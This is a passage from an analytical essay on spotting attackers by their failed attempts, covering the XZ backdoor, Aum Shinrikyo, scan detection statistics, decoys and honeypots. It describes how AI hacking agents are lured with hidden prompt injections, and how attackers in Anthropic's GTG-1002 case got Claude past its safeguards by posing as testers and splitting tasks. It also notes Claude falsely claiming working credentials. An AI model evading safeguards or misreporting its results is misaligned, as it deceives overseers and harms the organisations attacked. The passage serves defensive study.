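**Stuxnet.** With enough money, an attacker can copy even a physical plant. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The New York Times reported in January 2011, relying largely on unnamed experts, that Israel had tested the program at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. Neither Israel nor the United States, which the newspaper described as a partner in the operation, has officially confirmed this. If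 the report is right, much of the trial and error took place on machines that the Iranian operators could not see. The replica evidently did not reproduce everything the program would encounter. Stuxnet spread to computers outside the plant, and a Belarusian security company found it after a customer in Iran reportedly complained of a computer that kept restarting.

The attacker behind the XZ backdoor could copy the targeted software more easily, but still made a mistake. XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project, then hid a backdoor in the versions released in February and March 2024. On some systems, it would have let its owner in through the standard remote login service. All the software involved was free, so the attacker could test on as many private copies as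 they liked.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database on a test machine when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. Even logins that failed because of a wrong username took about half a second longer than they should have. He traced the delay to XZ and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, before it had reached most widely used stable releases. He also reported that the backdoor's first version had caused errors and crashes in some set-ups, which the attacker had tried to fix in the second version.

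The attacker behind the XZ backdoor had presumably tested whether it worked, but either didn't test whether anyone would notice the delay it caused or thought the delay too small to matter. Rehearsing on a private copy hides only the mistakes that the attacker thinks to look for, and the rest appear later on other people's machines. Relying on such mistakes to expose an attack would be unwise. An unusually persistent engineer discovered the XZ backdoor because he happened to be measuring something else, and an attacker who read his account would know to check the timing.

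### Weapons that someone has to try outdoors

Trials of physical weapons are harder to hide than trials on a private copy. A group can do some testing indoors, but it can't learn how a release works in a city without releasing something, and people may smell it or fall ill.

The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that attempted a long series of attacks between 1990 and 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary by Philipp Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, describes how the cult failed repeatedly and kept going. The dates that follow come mostly from Bleek's summary.

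In early 1990, cult members drove trucks around Tokyo and elsewhere, spraying what they hoped was a biological weapon near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. It apparently harmed nobody, and the authorities didn't notice. That autumn, police who still didn't know about the weapons programme arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The leaders feared a raid, so the cult dismantled its weapons facilities and didn't resume its biological work until 1992.

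The signs were much plainer in the summer of 1993. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* gives a day-by-day account. On 29 June, five residents of the Kameido district reported foul smells, which officials traced to the cult's eight-storey headquarters. The next day there were 41 complaints, some of them about nausea and vomiting. The cult refused to let officials inspect the building. Officials took air samples and watched the building from outside, but found no apparent health risk beyond the smell. On 1 July, neighbours saw mist coming from a cooling tower on the roof, and the environmental health office received 118 complaints.

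Police also collected samples, according to Bleek, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. By then the cult had moved on to sarin, a nerve agent. Japan's Ministry of Justice dates the cult's sarin plant from around November 1993 and lists a sarin attack on a lawyer on 9 May 1994, followed by one in Matsumoto on 27 June. The Matsumoto attack killed seven people and injured 591, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). On 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the subway attack, the Yomiuri Shimbun reported on its front page that investigators had found sarin residue in the soil near one of the cult's buildings, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ).

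The Kameido complaints came a year before the deaths in Matsumoto and almost 21 months before the subway attack. Few computer defenders can expect that much warning. The failures left traces, and officials went to the building, but the officials treated the release as a nuisance and lacked strong evidence of a crime. Naofumi Miyasaki of Japan's National Defense Academy told the Los Angeles Times that the government had overlooked the cult's capabilities for more than five years.

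In 1993 the cult was also testing a different weapon from the one it eventually killed people with. A defender who concluded only that this weapon didn't work would have missed that a group willing to attack the public had failed and would probably try again. Bleek similarly argues that failed attacks may be a warning of more successful ones. But he cautions against generalising from a single odd case, and thinks the cult's bungling explains its failures about as well as the difficulty of the task does. A more competent group would presumably leave fewer signs. The 1990 sprayings also show that a trial in the open air isn't enough to give a warning, since the authorities missed even those outside the parliament.

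### Where attackers still have to fail live

The table roughly sorts targets by how much an attacker can rehearse. It assumes a capable attacker with no inside help, except in the supplier case, where the intruder is already inside.

| Target | What the attacker can copy | What remains to try live |
|---|---|---|
| Popular software in its standard configuration | Nearly everything | Perhaps one attempt |
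| The same software with a secret that differs on each machine | Everything except the secret | Guesses at the secret, unless the system discloses it |
| An industrial plant | The equipment, if the attacker can afford it | Getting in, and any local differences |
| A particular company's internal network | Many of the individual products | Finding a route, working credentials and gaps between the defences |
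| A supplier's build and release process | Parts of it, after a break-in | Whether a change reaches customers unnoticed |
| A service whose code never leaves its owner | Similar software at best | Most of the search |
| A weapon for use in a public place | Some of the preparation | The release itself |

Failures give poor warning for the targets in the first row, which include much of the software that faces the internet. For these targets, it seems better to put the effort into finding the flaws first, by searching the same code an attacker would, and into installing fixes quickly. A company can expect more warning once an intruder reaches its internal network, because a private copy is least likely to match the real system there. The break-in may well produce no failures, so they will mostly come from someone who is already inside.

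Deceiving people also has to happen live. An attacker can use a language model to polish a fraudulent email in private, but TrustedSec points out that the message still has to get through the filters and convince its recipient, who "may also just report it". Such a report could give a company a very early warning, if its staff know where to send it and somebody reads it.

Owners have some control over which row they are in. Giving each machine its own secret, which no ordinary request reveals, moves failures from the attacker's private copy to the live machine. Changing the standard configuration may help too, although an attacker can copy a common change as easily as the original. All these measures increase the number of live failures, but they don't help anyone tell those failures apart from ordinary users' mistakes.

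## Separating an attacker's failures from ordinary errors

A defender can learn very little from a single failed attempt, even on a live system with good logs. People mistype their passwords and follow links to pages that no longer exist. A program with an expired password may retry it every five minutes for weeks. An attacker's failure often produces the same log entry as one of these errors, so it is evidence of an attack only if attackers fail more often than everyone else or in ways that others don't.

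### Adding up the failures from one source

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to detect scanners by how often their connections fail. Scanners are computers that contact many machines on a network to find one offering a particular service. An attacker running a scan doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most of the connections fail, whereas an ordinary visitor usually has a working address already.

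They assumed that a connection succeeds with probability 0.8 from an ordinary source and 0.2 from a scanner. A failure is then four times as likely from a scanner (0.8 against 0.2), and a success is four times as likely from an ordinary source. For each source, the test keeps a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the source is a scanner divided by their probability if it is ordinary. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 4, and each success divides it by 4.

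To detect 99% of scanners while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary sources, the test flags a source once its ratio reaches 0.99/0.01, or 99. It declares a source ordinary at 1/99, and in between it waits for the next connection. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and a fourth gives 256, which crosses the threshold. A source that also has some successes needs four more failures than successes. (Because the fourth failure overshoots 99 by so much, the test would wrongly flag only about 0.4% of ordinary sources if the assumptions held.)

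The test counts only the first connection to each machine, so a program that tries the same dead address a thousand times adds only one failure.

Jung and colleagues ran the test on a day of connection records from each of two research laboratories, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). Both already used Bro, a detector that flagged a source once it had tried 20 different addresses. The sequential test flagged every scanner that Bro had found, 122 at LBL and 7 at ICSI. It needed about four connections on average and never more than six, while Bro needed about 21 on average at LBL and 36 at ICSI.

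At LBL, the test also flagged 33 of the 2,811 apparently harmless sources that had contacted at least four machines. Twenty-nine of them were web crawlers, which visit sites automatically to index them, or proxies, which pass on requests from many people. Jung and colleagues point out that a crawler really is scanning the site, and that a proxy may carry an attacker's traffic along with everyone else's, so flagging them may not have been a mistake. There were no false alarms at ICSI, but only 96 harmless sources there had contacted enough machines to test.

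Jung and colleagues could not fully check the test's accuracy because nobody knew for certain which sources were scanners. Where Bro had no verdict, they generally treated a source as suspect if more than 80% of the machines it contacted had failed to answer properly, which is almost the same property the test measures. They admit that this argument is "nearly circular". The agreement with Bro is better evidence, although Bro also relied partly on counting failures.

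LBL used Bro's alarms to block scanners automatically, and its experience suggests that acting on failures can help a lot. Attackers usually compromised a machine within a few hours when the blocking broke down, compared with days to weeks when it worked. These figures are the operators' impressions, not experimental results, but LBL had relied on such blocking for years.

An attacker who knows about the test can beat it by also connecting to servers known to work, because each success cancels a failure. An attacker who alternates between successes and failures will never reach either threshold. The attacker can also divide the failures among many sources, each of which starts with a ratio of 1.

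### When almost nobody is an attacker

The probability that a source with a ratio of 99 is an attacker also depends on how common attackers are, so it isn't necessarily 99%. Attackers were very common at LBL, where Jung and colleagues labeled about 14,100 of the 16,900 sources that contacted at least four machines as malicious or suspect. This helps explain why nearly all of the roughly 13,900 alarms were correct.

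For most defenders, attacks are much rarer. Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions. The detector will raise about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for a small site with a few dozen users. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion and gives a false alarm on one event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of all alarms are real. Catching more intrusions makes little difference. At the lower false alarm rate, improving detection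 from 70% to 100% raises the share of real alarms only from 58% to 66%.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will put up with. Studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. In the earlier model, once people stop reading the alarms, the notice chance d is close to zero however many failures the detector catches. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* describes a common version of this problem, in which monitoring systems label blocked attempts as purely informational and staff routinely ignore them. Kaspersky sells security monitoring, but the complaint is plausible because a blocked attempt looks like a problem already solved.

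One response is to require a longer run of failures before raising an alarm. If one session in 100,000 is an attack, the odds are still about 400 to 1 against an attack after four failures in a row. Nine in a row multiply the starting odds by about 262,000, which makes an attack more likely than not. Raising the threshold from four to nine makes little difference against an attacker who expects 999 failures, but one who needs only five attempts will get in before the alarm.

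This calculation assumes that ordinary failures are independent, but a crawler with an outdated list of addresses will fail nine times almost as easily as four. Waiting for more failures also uses up lead time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. Such a policy would make sense only if the attacker were slow enough to allow the wait.

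### Decoys

Defenders can avoid much of this problem by watching decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch. A decoy can be a computer or service, known as a honeypot, but it can also be a fake account, a file of invented customer records, or a password that opens nothing.

Suppose the company above plants a decoy that only 3 of the 10 daily attackers touch, and that one ordinary session in ten million touches it by accident. The decoy then gives three correct alarms a day and one false alarm every ten days, so about 97% of its alarms are correct. It misses most of the attacks, but so few of its alarms are false that someone might read them.

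A decoy can also reveal an attacker whose attempts seem to be succeeding. Logging in with a planted password may look like progress to the attacker and produce no error message. But a decoy depends on the attacker exploring, and someone who has rehearsed on a copy of the system and knows where to go may never come near it.

Decoys take work to build and maintain, and their owner has to exclude backup programs and inventory tools, because these touch everything. Attackers may also recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an automated attacker called Rouxii correctly identified open source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the tell-tale signs, but in only 19% without the list. The rehearsal problem applies here too, because anyone can download an open source honeypot and study it.

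More convincing decoys are becoming cheap to run. *Honeyval (2026)* tested web honeypots in which a language model writes the replies. AI hacking agents mostly failed to recognise these honeypots as fake, and sent them about 2.6 times as many requests on average as they sent to simple rule-based decoys. The honeypots also cost less to run, on average, than the agents attacking them. A longer interaction gives the defender more traces to examine and may keep the agent away from the real target for a while, although an attacker running many agents could tolerate losing a few.

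*Beyond Pattern Matching (2026)* applies the idea inside an AI agent. The developer gives the agent some fake tools that none of its proper tasks require. If the agent calls one, the developer treats the call as proof of a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text the agent reads. The paper claims "one hundred percent precision", meaning that every alarm is real. That seems too strong, because language models sometimes choose the wrong tool without any attacker's help, and they may easily call a fake tool with an inviting name by mistake.

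### Combining several kinds of evidence

Defenders can also raise an alarm only when several signs appear together. If two detectors each catch 99% of attacks and each give false alarms on 1% of ordinary sessions, and their errors are independent, one ordinary session in 10,000 sets off both. The company's 10,000 daily false alarms fall to 100, and about 9% of the remaining alarms are real. A third such detector reduces false alarms to about one a day, and 91% of alarms are then real.

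Errors are rarely that independent. A travelling employee may mistype a password and log in from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning local time, all because of the trip. Requiring every sign also misses attacks. If each detector catches 70% of attacks instead of 99%, all three flag the same attack only about a third of the time. Adding up scores, as the sequential test does, avoids requiring every sign, but the defender then needs to know how often each sign occurs among ordinary users.

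Kaspersky argues that legitimate operations rarely produce hundreds of login failures within ten minutes on four different systems. It offers no data, but the combination is sensible because the number, speed and spread of the failures each rule out different innocent explanations. One person with a forgotten password is unlikely to fail hundreds of times, and a single broken program might fail that often, but probably on only one system.

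The security company Elastic recommends prioritizing outcomes, such as a program that processes uploaded data suddenly opening a command line, or someone using stolen credentials from an unusual place. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 breach by correlating scattered signals. Outcomes are harder to explain away than failures, but they come later. A stolen credential means that at least one attempt has already worked, so a defender who waits for this kind of evidence loses some or all of the lead time that the failures offered.

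### Working out which visitors are AI agents

An AI agent may keep searching for longer than a person would, so it would help to know when one is trying to break in. The best-known attempt to count such agents on the internet is a honeypot run by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account by one of its creators, cites several security reports that bots generate nearly half of all internet traffic. Most bots follow fixed scripts, so the honeypot has to distinguish AI agents from scripted bots as well as from people.

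For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up decoy servers that accepted remote logins, and hid prompt injections in the welcome message, in some files and in the output of common commands. A scripted bot can't follow a new instruction written in English, so a visitor that follows one is probably a person or a language model.

The researchers then used response time to tell AI agents from people. In their own tests, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o took 1.2 seconds on average between commands and usually answered within 1.7 seconds. A person needs several seconds to read an instruction and type a reply. Speed alone would not have identified the agents, because ordinary bots were even faster, averaging about 0.7 seconds.

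In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. One of the eight followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who happened to comply, although it could have been a slow agent.

The public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* lists 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents in its latest counts, which run to December 2025. Palisade calls three of the agents "confirmed" because they passed both tests. The 14 came from only seven internet addresses, two of them nearly identical, so there may be fewer than seven separate attackers.

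The base-rate problem applies here too. If one interaction in a million passed the prompt injection test by accident, the honeypot would have recorded about 17 potential agents even if none were real. The timing test makes the three confirmed cases more credible, but a person could paste a prepared reply quickly, and the cut-off comes from a small number of tests on one model.

The honeypot could also have missed many agents. It would classify a model that spends ten seconds reasoning before each command as human, and one that ignores the hidden instructions as a scripted bot. Pasquini and colleagues report that agents are getting better at detecting and rejecting such instructions. The measured share of AI agents among visitors didn't rise between the first report and December 2025, which could mean that few attackers were using agents against servers like these, or that the test was getting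 worse at detecting them. The honeypot also covered only one type of service, so its results are weak evidence about attacks on large companies.

Symantec later obtained much firmer evidence with a different decoy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 external requests. One attacker was looking for other people's language models to run an attack agent at the owners' expense. In the summer of 2026, Symantec's researchers captured the agent's full instructions, which covered about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. With these instructions, the researchers did not have to guess the type of attacker from response times. But the method works only on attackers who use other people's models, because those who run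 their own do not send their instructions to a decoy.

Pasquini and colleagues try to identify the model behind an agent without seeing its instructions. Their decoys offer something valuable, such as the keys to a software system, but first ask the agent for information, such as the name of its model and a written record of the change it wants to make. The agent may lie about the name, but its choice of words and details still gives clues. In laboratory tests, the method picked the correct model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time.

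They also identified the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands, in 92% of runs with four candidates. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by masking them. If the agent then tries to log in with the masked version, the defender learns something about the harness. The failed login is useful evidence because a person would be unlikely to make that mistake.

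These figures come from choosing among known candidates, and accuracy would presumably fall with unfamiliar models or with attackers who rewrite their agents' text. A defender could still use such clues to link attempts from different addresses, but couldn't tell from them whether the agent is hostile, because an attacker and an honest customer may use the same model in the same harness.

### Legitimate agents also fail

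Companies now give AI agents ordinary work, such as writing software and looking after servers, and these agents also fail. An agent that can't install a package may try five other ways, and one that loses track of what it has done may repeat a command that already worked. Elastic lists this repetition, along with malformed commands that follow skilful ones, among the signs of an AI agent in the Hugging Face breach. It recommends using these signs only as context for other evidence, which seems right, since an agent doing legitimate work could easily produce them too.

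Nobody seems to have published a measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how often legitimate agents fail on live systems. Jung and colleagues' test gives some idea of how much that rate matters. The table keeps their scanner's failure rate at 80% and raises the failure rate of ordinary sources. The last column uses their approximate formula.

| Ordinary failure rate | Ordinary sources wrongly flagged by the original test | Failures in a row needed after adjusting the test | Average connections before the adjusted test flags a scanner |
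|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 4 | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 8 |
| 40% | 16% | 7 | 13 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 23 |

If legitimate agents fail half the time, the original test is no better than a coin toss at deciding whether one of them is an attacker. Adjusting the test can restore the 1% false alarm rate, but a scanner can then make more than four times as many connections before the alarm. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) noted that machines and services constantly appeared and disappeared on many networks, which makes honest connections fail even without AI agents.

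A company could reduce the problem by giving each approved agent its own account and comparing the agent's failures with its past record. The test for human users could then stay strict. But a looser standard for approved agents would also protect an agent that an attacker has hijacked, or one that has started to look for a way around its restrictions. As a compromise, Elastic suggests filtering out routine noise, such as repeated package installations on machines that build software, but keeping alarms for serious outcomes on even when an approved agent triggers them.

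Decoys may also become less reliable as agents become more common. A person fixing a broken website has little reason to open a file called "old passwords", but an agent on the same task might read every file it can find and try whatever looks useful. If the owner never gave the agent permission to use those passwords, trying one counts as an attempt, even though a security team looking only for outside attackers might call it a false alarm.

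## Finding failures spread across many sources, targets and weeks

The sequential test by Jung and colleagues scores one source at a time, so an attacker can stay below its threshold by using many sources. Spreading attempts thinly over sources, targets or weeks doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it lowers the chance d of being noticed. Defenders can respond by pooling weak traces from many sources, targets or days so that together they stand out.

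### Adding up the failures

Suppose a company averages 10,000 failed logins a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is roughly the square root of that number, or 100. One day, an attacker adds 1,000 failures, one from each of 1,000 addresses. A rule that flags an address after four failures won't flag any of them. But the day's total is now about 11,000, ten standard deviations above normal, which would essentially never happen by chance.

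If the attacker spreads the same 1,000 failures over 100 days, each day has only ten extra, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Adding up all 100 days raises the excess to only about one standard deviation, because the random variation adds up too. The normal total is 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, and chance alone produces an excess of 1,000 or more about one time in six.

The defender can do better by counting only one category of failure. Suppose all the attacker's failures fall in a category that normally makes up 1% of the total, such as login attempts with usernames that don't exist. That category has about 100 failures a day with a standard deviation of 10, and over 100 days the attack again stands out by ten standard deviations.

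| Length of attack | What the defender adds up | Extra failures | Normal total | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All failures that day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 days | All failures on one day | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 days | All failures over 100 days | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 days | One narrow category over 100 days | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

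The defender may not have time to pool failures over many days. In the narrow category, the excess reaches five standard deviations after 25 days. By then the attacker has made 250 attempts and, with p = 0.001, has a 22% chance of having got in. If the defender pools all failures, reaching five standard deviations takes 2,500 days, or almost seven years. But spreading attempts thinly also slows the attacker. At ten attempts a day, the attacker should expect to wait about 100 days for a success.

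The defender usually doesn't know in advance which category to watch. A defender who checks 1,000 categories every day and investigates anything above three standard deviations will get more than one false alarm a day. At five standard deviations, false alarms fall to about one every ten years.

Real traffic varies more than this model assumes. Failures may rise after a holiday, or when a company makes everyone change their password. If the true standard deviation is 500 instead of 100, the attacker's 1,000 failures in one day are only two standard deviations above the average. Slow changes are worse because they don't average out. If ordinary failures rise by 1% and stay there, they add 10,000 failures over 100 days, ten times as many as the attacker adds.

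### Eight years of password guessing at one laboratory

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, tried pooling on real records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the two sites that Jung and colleagues had used. The records covered about 12.9 million login attempts between 2005 and 2012 through SSH, a standard way of controlling a computer remotely. Javed and Paxson first removed the easy cases, 7,476 machines that had failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour without succeeding.

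Javed and Paxson then counted the failures in every 100 password logins to the whole site, whoever made them. They preferred batches of 100 to fixed periods because two failures out of four logins may mean nothing, while 25 out of 50 is striking. In ordinary use, a batch had about 7 failures, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If every login had the same independent chance of failing, the standard deviation would be only about 2.6. They suggest that it is higher because some users fail more than others and because a person who has forgotten a password will probably fail again.

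Their detector keeps a running sum. For each batch, it adds the number of failures minus 12 (the average of 7 plus an allowance of 5), but never lets the sum fall below zero. The alarm goes off when the sum passes 20. An ordinary batch lowers the sum by about 5. An attack that adds ten failures to each batch raises it by about 5, so it would set off the alarm after about five batches, or one day at this site.

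The detector's expected false alarm rate was about two a year. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 would reduce that to about one every 55 years and delay detection by only two batches. These rates come from a model that allows for the extra variation. The model seems to have been about right, since it predicted 16 false alarms in eight years of records without known attacks, and the detector gave 12.

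An alarm indicates that an attack is under way but doesn't identify the attackers. To identify them, Javed and Paxson excluded anyone who had previously logged in from the same machine under the same username, then looked, partly by hand, for machines trying the same servers or usernames. The detector flagged 99 periods, of which nine were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking machines. The method classed only 37 innocent machines as attackers.

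In one campaign in the autumn of 2009, 1,734 machines attacked five servers, each averaging between five and six attempts an hour. A threshold on each source's attempts at each server would have missed all 35 campaigns. Counting each source's attempts across the whole site would have caught many, but at least three spread their attempts too thinly to be detected that way.

The detector can also miss slow attacks. Javed and Paxson chose its settings to catch attacks that add at least ten failures per batch, so an attacker could make up to 45 attempts a day on average without triggering it. But at that rate, if each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the attacker would need about 22 days on average to succeed.

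Two of the campaigns succeeded, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of them. That campaign first appeared in July 2007 and returned in October and November, so an alarm in July could have helped if the break-in came later. But Javed and Paxson ran their detector on old logs and don't report how many failures came before either break-in. Their results are good evidence that pooling can find thinly spread failures with few false alarms, but much weaker evidence that the warning comes in time.

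### Comparing notes between sites

Sixteen of the 35 campaigns also appeared in records from at least one of four other places. On average, about 70% of the attacking machines in these campaigns appeared at more than one site in the same period. One of the four was a pair of decoy servers in Norway. In 78 days from October 2009, the decoys received 44,513 login attempts from 4,158 machines, an average of roughly ten per machine.

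The Norwegian records come from Peter Hansteen, who called the network of machines behind these attempts the Hail Mary Cloud. Hansteen (2013) reports in *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* that the network kept breaking into Linux machines for several years, even after some media attention. Publicity evidently doesn't stop an attack if the owners of the targets don't act on it.

The way separate machines divide the work may also show that they are coordinated. Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. The attempts went through usernames in order from "aaa", with the machines almost perfectly synchronized. Each attempt alone was unremarkable, but unrelated machines would not have continued each other's list. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting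 Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, suggest that identifying the attackers' software could also connect the attempts, since attackers probably run the same software on all their machines to save effort.

Comparing records across sites helps only when the attacker has several targets. Another campaign against the laboratory used 88 machines to try six usernames, all valid there, and appeared at none of the other sites.

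### Too few failures to add up

Pooling also requires enough failures to add up, and a careful attacker may not produce enough. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected an intrusion into its corporate systems by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. According to Microsoft (2024), the group targeted a limited number of accounts, made few attempts and sent them through a large, changing set of home internet addresses that legitimate users also used. It got into an old test account with no second login step, and from there reached employees' email.

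*Microsoft Says State-Sponsored Attackers Accessed Senior Leaders' Emails* (Crouse, 2024) reports that the intruders had gained access in November 2023. Detection therefore took six to ten weeks. Investigators identified the attack by reviewing logs of email activity, which is evidence that an attack has already succeeded. The password-spray alert that Microsoft recommends to its customers also goes off only after a spray has worked, so it gives no lead time.

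Microsoft doesn't say how many logins failed. If there were a few dozen, adding them to the company's total would have made no visible difference. Counting failures on a smaller set of accounts might have worked, since an old test account should have few logins of any kind, and even three failures there would be unusual. But someone has to remember that the account exists in order to monitor it.

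An attacker who tries many accounts is easier to find this way. Microsoft (2024) described password spraying from a network of compromised routers that it calls CovertNetwork-1658. The operators made very few sign-in attempts on each account but tried many accounts at each target. If 5,000 accounts have one extra failure each, no account looks odd, but the organisation has 5,000 more failures than usual.

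### Do surges of scanning predict new vulnerabilities?

GreyNoise, a security company, pools data much more widely by running sensors across the internet that record who tries to scan or break into them. GreyNoise (2025) looked at spikes in this activity against edge devices, such as firewalls and remote access tools, which sit between a company's network and the internet. It then checked whether a new CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, followed each spike. Of 216 spikes since September 2024, GreyNoise found that 80% were followed by a new CVE for the same technology within six weeks, and 50% within three weeks.

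Most of the spikes were attempts to exploit older, known flaws. GreyNoise thinks the attackers may have been testing inputs to find a new flaw, in which case these attempts were the kind of failures that could serve as a warning. Its other explanation is that the attackers were listing exposed machines to use later.

The 80% means little without a base rate, which is how often a new CVE appears within six weeks of an ordinary day. A vendor that publishes fixes every month would have a new CVE in every six-week window, whether or not there was a spike. GreyNoise's summary and press release for the 2025 study don't give a base rate. Bob Rudis, its vice-president of data science, described the method in CyberWire's *Research Saturday* (2025) as taking a spike and looking up when the next related CVEs came out. That method doesn't include a comparison with periods without a spike.

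A rough calculation suggests that GreyNoise's results are about what chance would produce for products with roughly one disclosure a month. If new CVEs appear at random, about once every 26 days on average, 80% of six-week periods will contain at least one, and so will 55% of three-week periods. GreyNoise's figures were 80% and 50%. They would be stronger evidence if disclosures were rarer.

The choice of products probably also raised the percentage. GreyNoise started with a wider range of technologies but, after filtering out ambiguous cases, saw the pattern only in products from eight vendors.

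A follow-up study by GreyNoise (2026) made this comparison using 147.8 million sessions over 103 days, aimed at products from 18 vendors. About half of the 104 surges were followed within three weeks by a disclosure from the same vendor, 36% more than chance would produce, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*. If this is a relative increase, chance alone would put a disclosure after about 37% of surges, or 38 of the 104. The roughly 52 observed would then be only about 14 more than expected by chance.

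The advantage over chance seems to shrink over longer periods. With the same base rate, chance would give about 60% within six weeks, and Cybersecurity Dive reports the actual share was nearly two thirds. Several surges also preceded the same disclosure. GreyNoise matched 68 surges to only 33 vulnerabilities, and counted eight before a single Cisco disclosure. It says statistical testing ruled out coincidence, which may be right, but these repeats make the evidence weaker than 104 surges would suggest.

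GreyNoise's founder, Andrew Morris, says in CyberScoop's *Network 'background noise' may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* that the pattern is "like clockwork now". But in its report, as quoted by SC Media, the company asks readers to treat the findings as "hypotheses worth investigating, not as validated detection logic". The report's more cautious wording fits the numbers better. GreyNoise also has a commercial interest, since it sells this kind of advance notice, as its *Early warning* shows.

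Even a reliable signal would give less warning than it seems to. GreyNoise puts the median gap between a surge and disclosure at 11 days, but lead time ends with the first harmful success, which may come before disclosure. GreyNoise cites research by the security company Mandiant that found exploitation now begins seven days before disclosure on average. Some surges may come from attackers who already have a working exploit and are looking for places to use it.

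### What an AI company can add up

A company running an AI system can pool attempts that no single target could connect. Suppose an attacker adds 100 failures a day at each of 30 companies like the one in the earlier example. Each company sees an excess of one standard deviation. Anyone who could add up all 30 would see 3,000 extra failures against a standard deviation of about 550, an excess of 5.5 standard deviations. The company running the AI system can also sort the attempts by account and leave out ordinary users, whose failures would otherwise hide the attacker's.

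The best-documented example is the campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and at its peak it made thousands of requests, several per second.

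The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. This is pooling over time and tasks, since only the whole series of requests could have provided the signal.

Anthropic gives no count of failed attempts, but there must have been many, since Claude systematically tested stolen credentials across the systems it found and most of the 30 targets have no confirmed intrusion. Claude also sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. These false claims hindered the attackers, but they could also mislead a defender. An overseer who reads only the model's summary might miss failures that appear in the record of its commands.

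Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. In one example from its report, Claude took one to four hours to get from scanning a target to exploring its internal network, with a few minutes of human review. One agent working without a break could do this at least 60 times in ten days. The bans must have stopped some of the activity earlier, but taking days to respond is very slow by comparison.

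The warning came too late for the organisations that the group had already breached. It may have been early enough for some of the others, though Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or how many intrusions it prevented. Anthropic could see only how its own models were used. If the group had switched to another company's model halfway through, each company would have seen only part of the series, and perhaps neither would have found its part sustained enough to investigate.

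Anthropic has continued to track such groups. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 of these designations under Anthropic's September 2026 report on AI misuse.

### What keeps organisations from pooling

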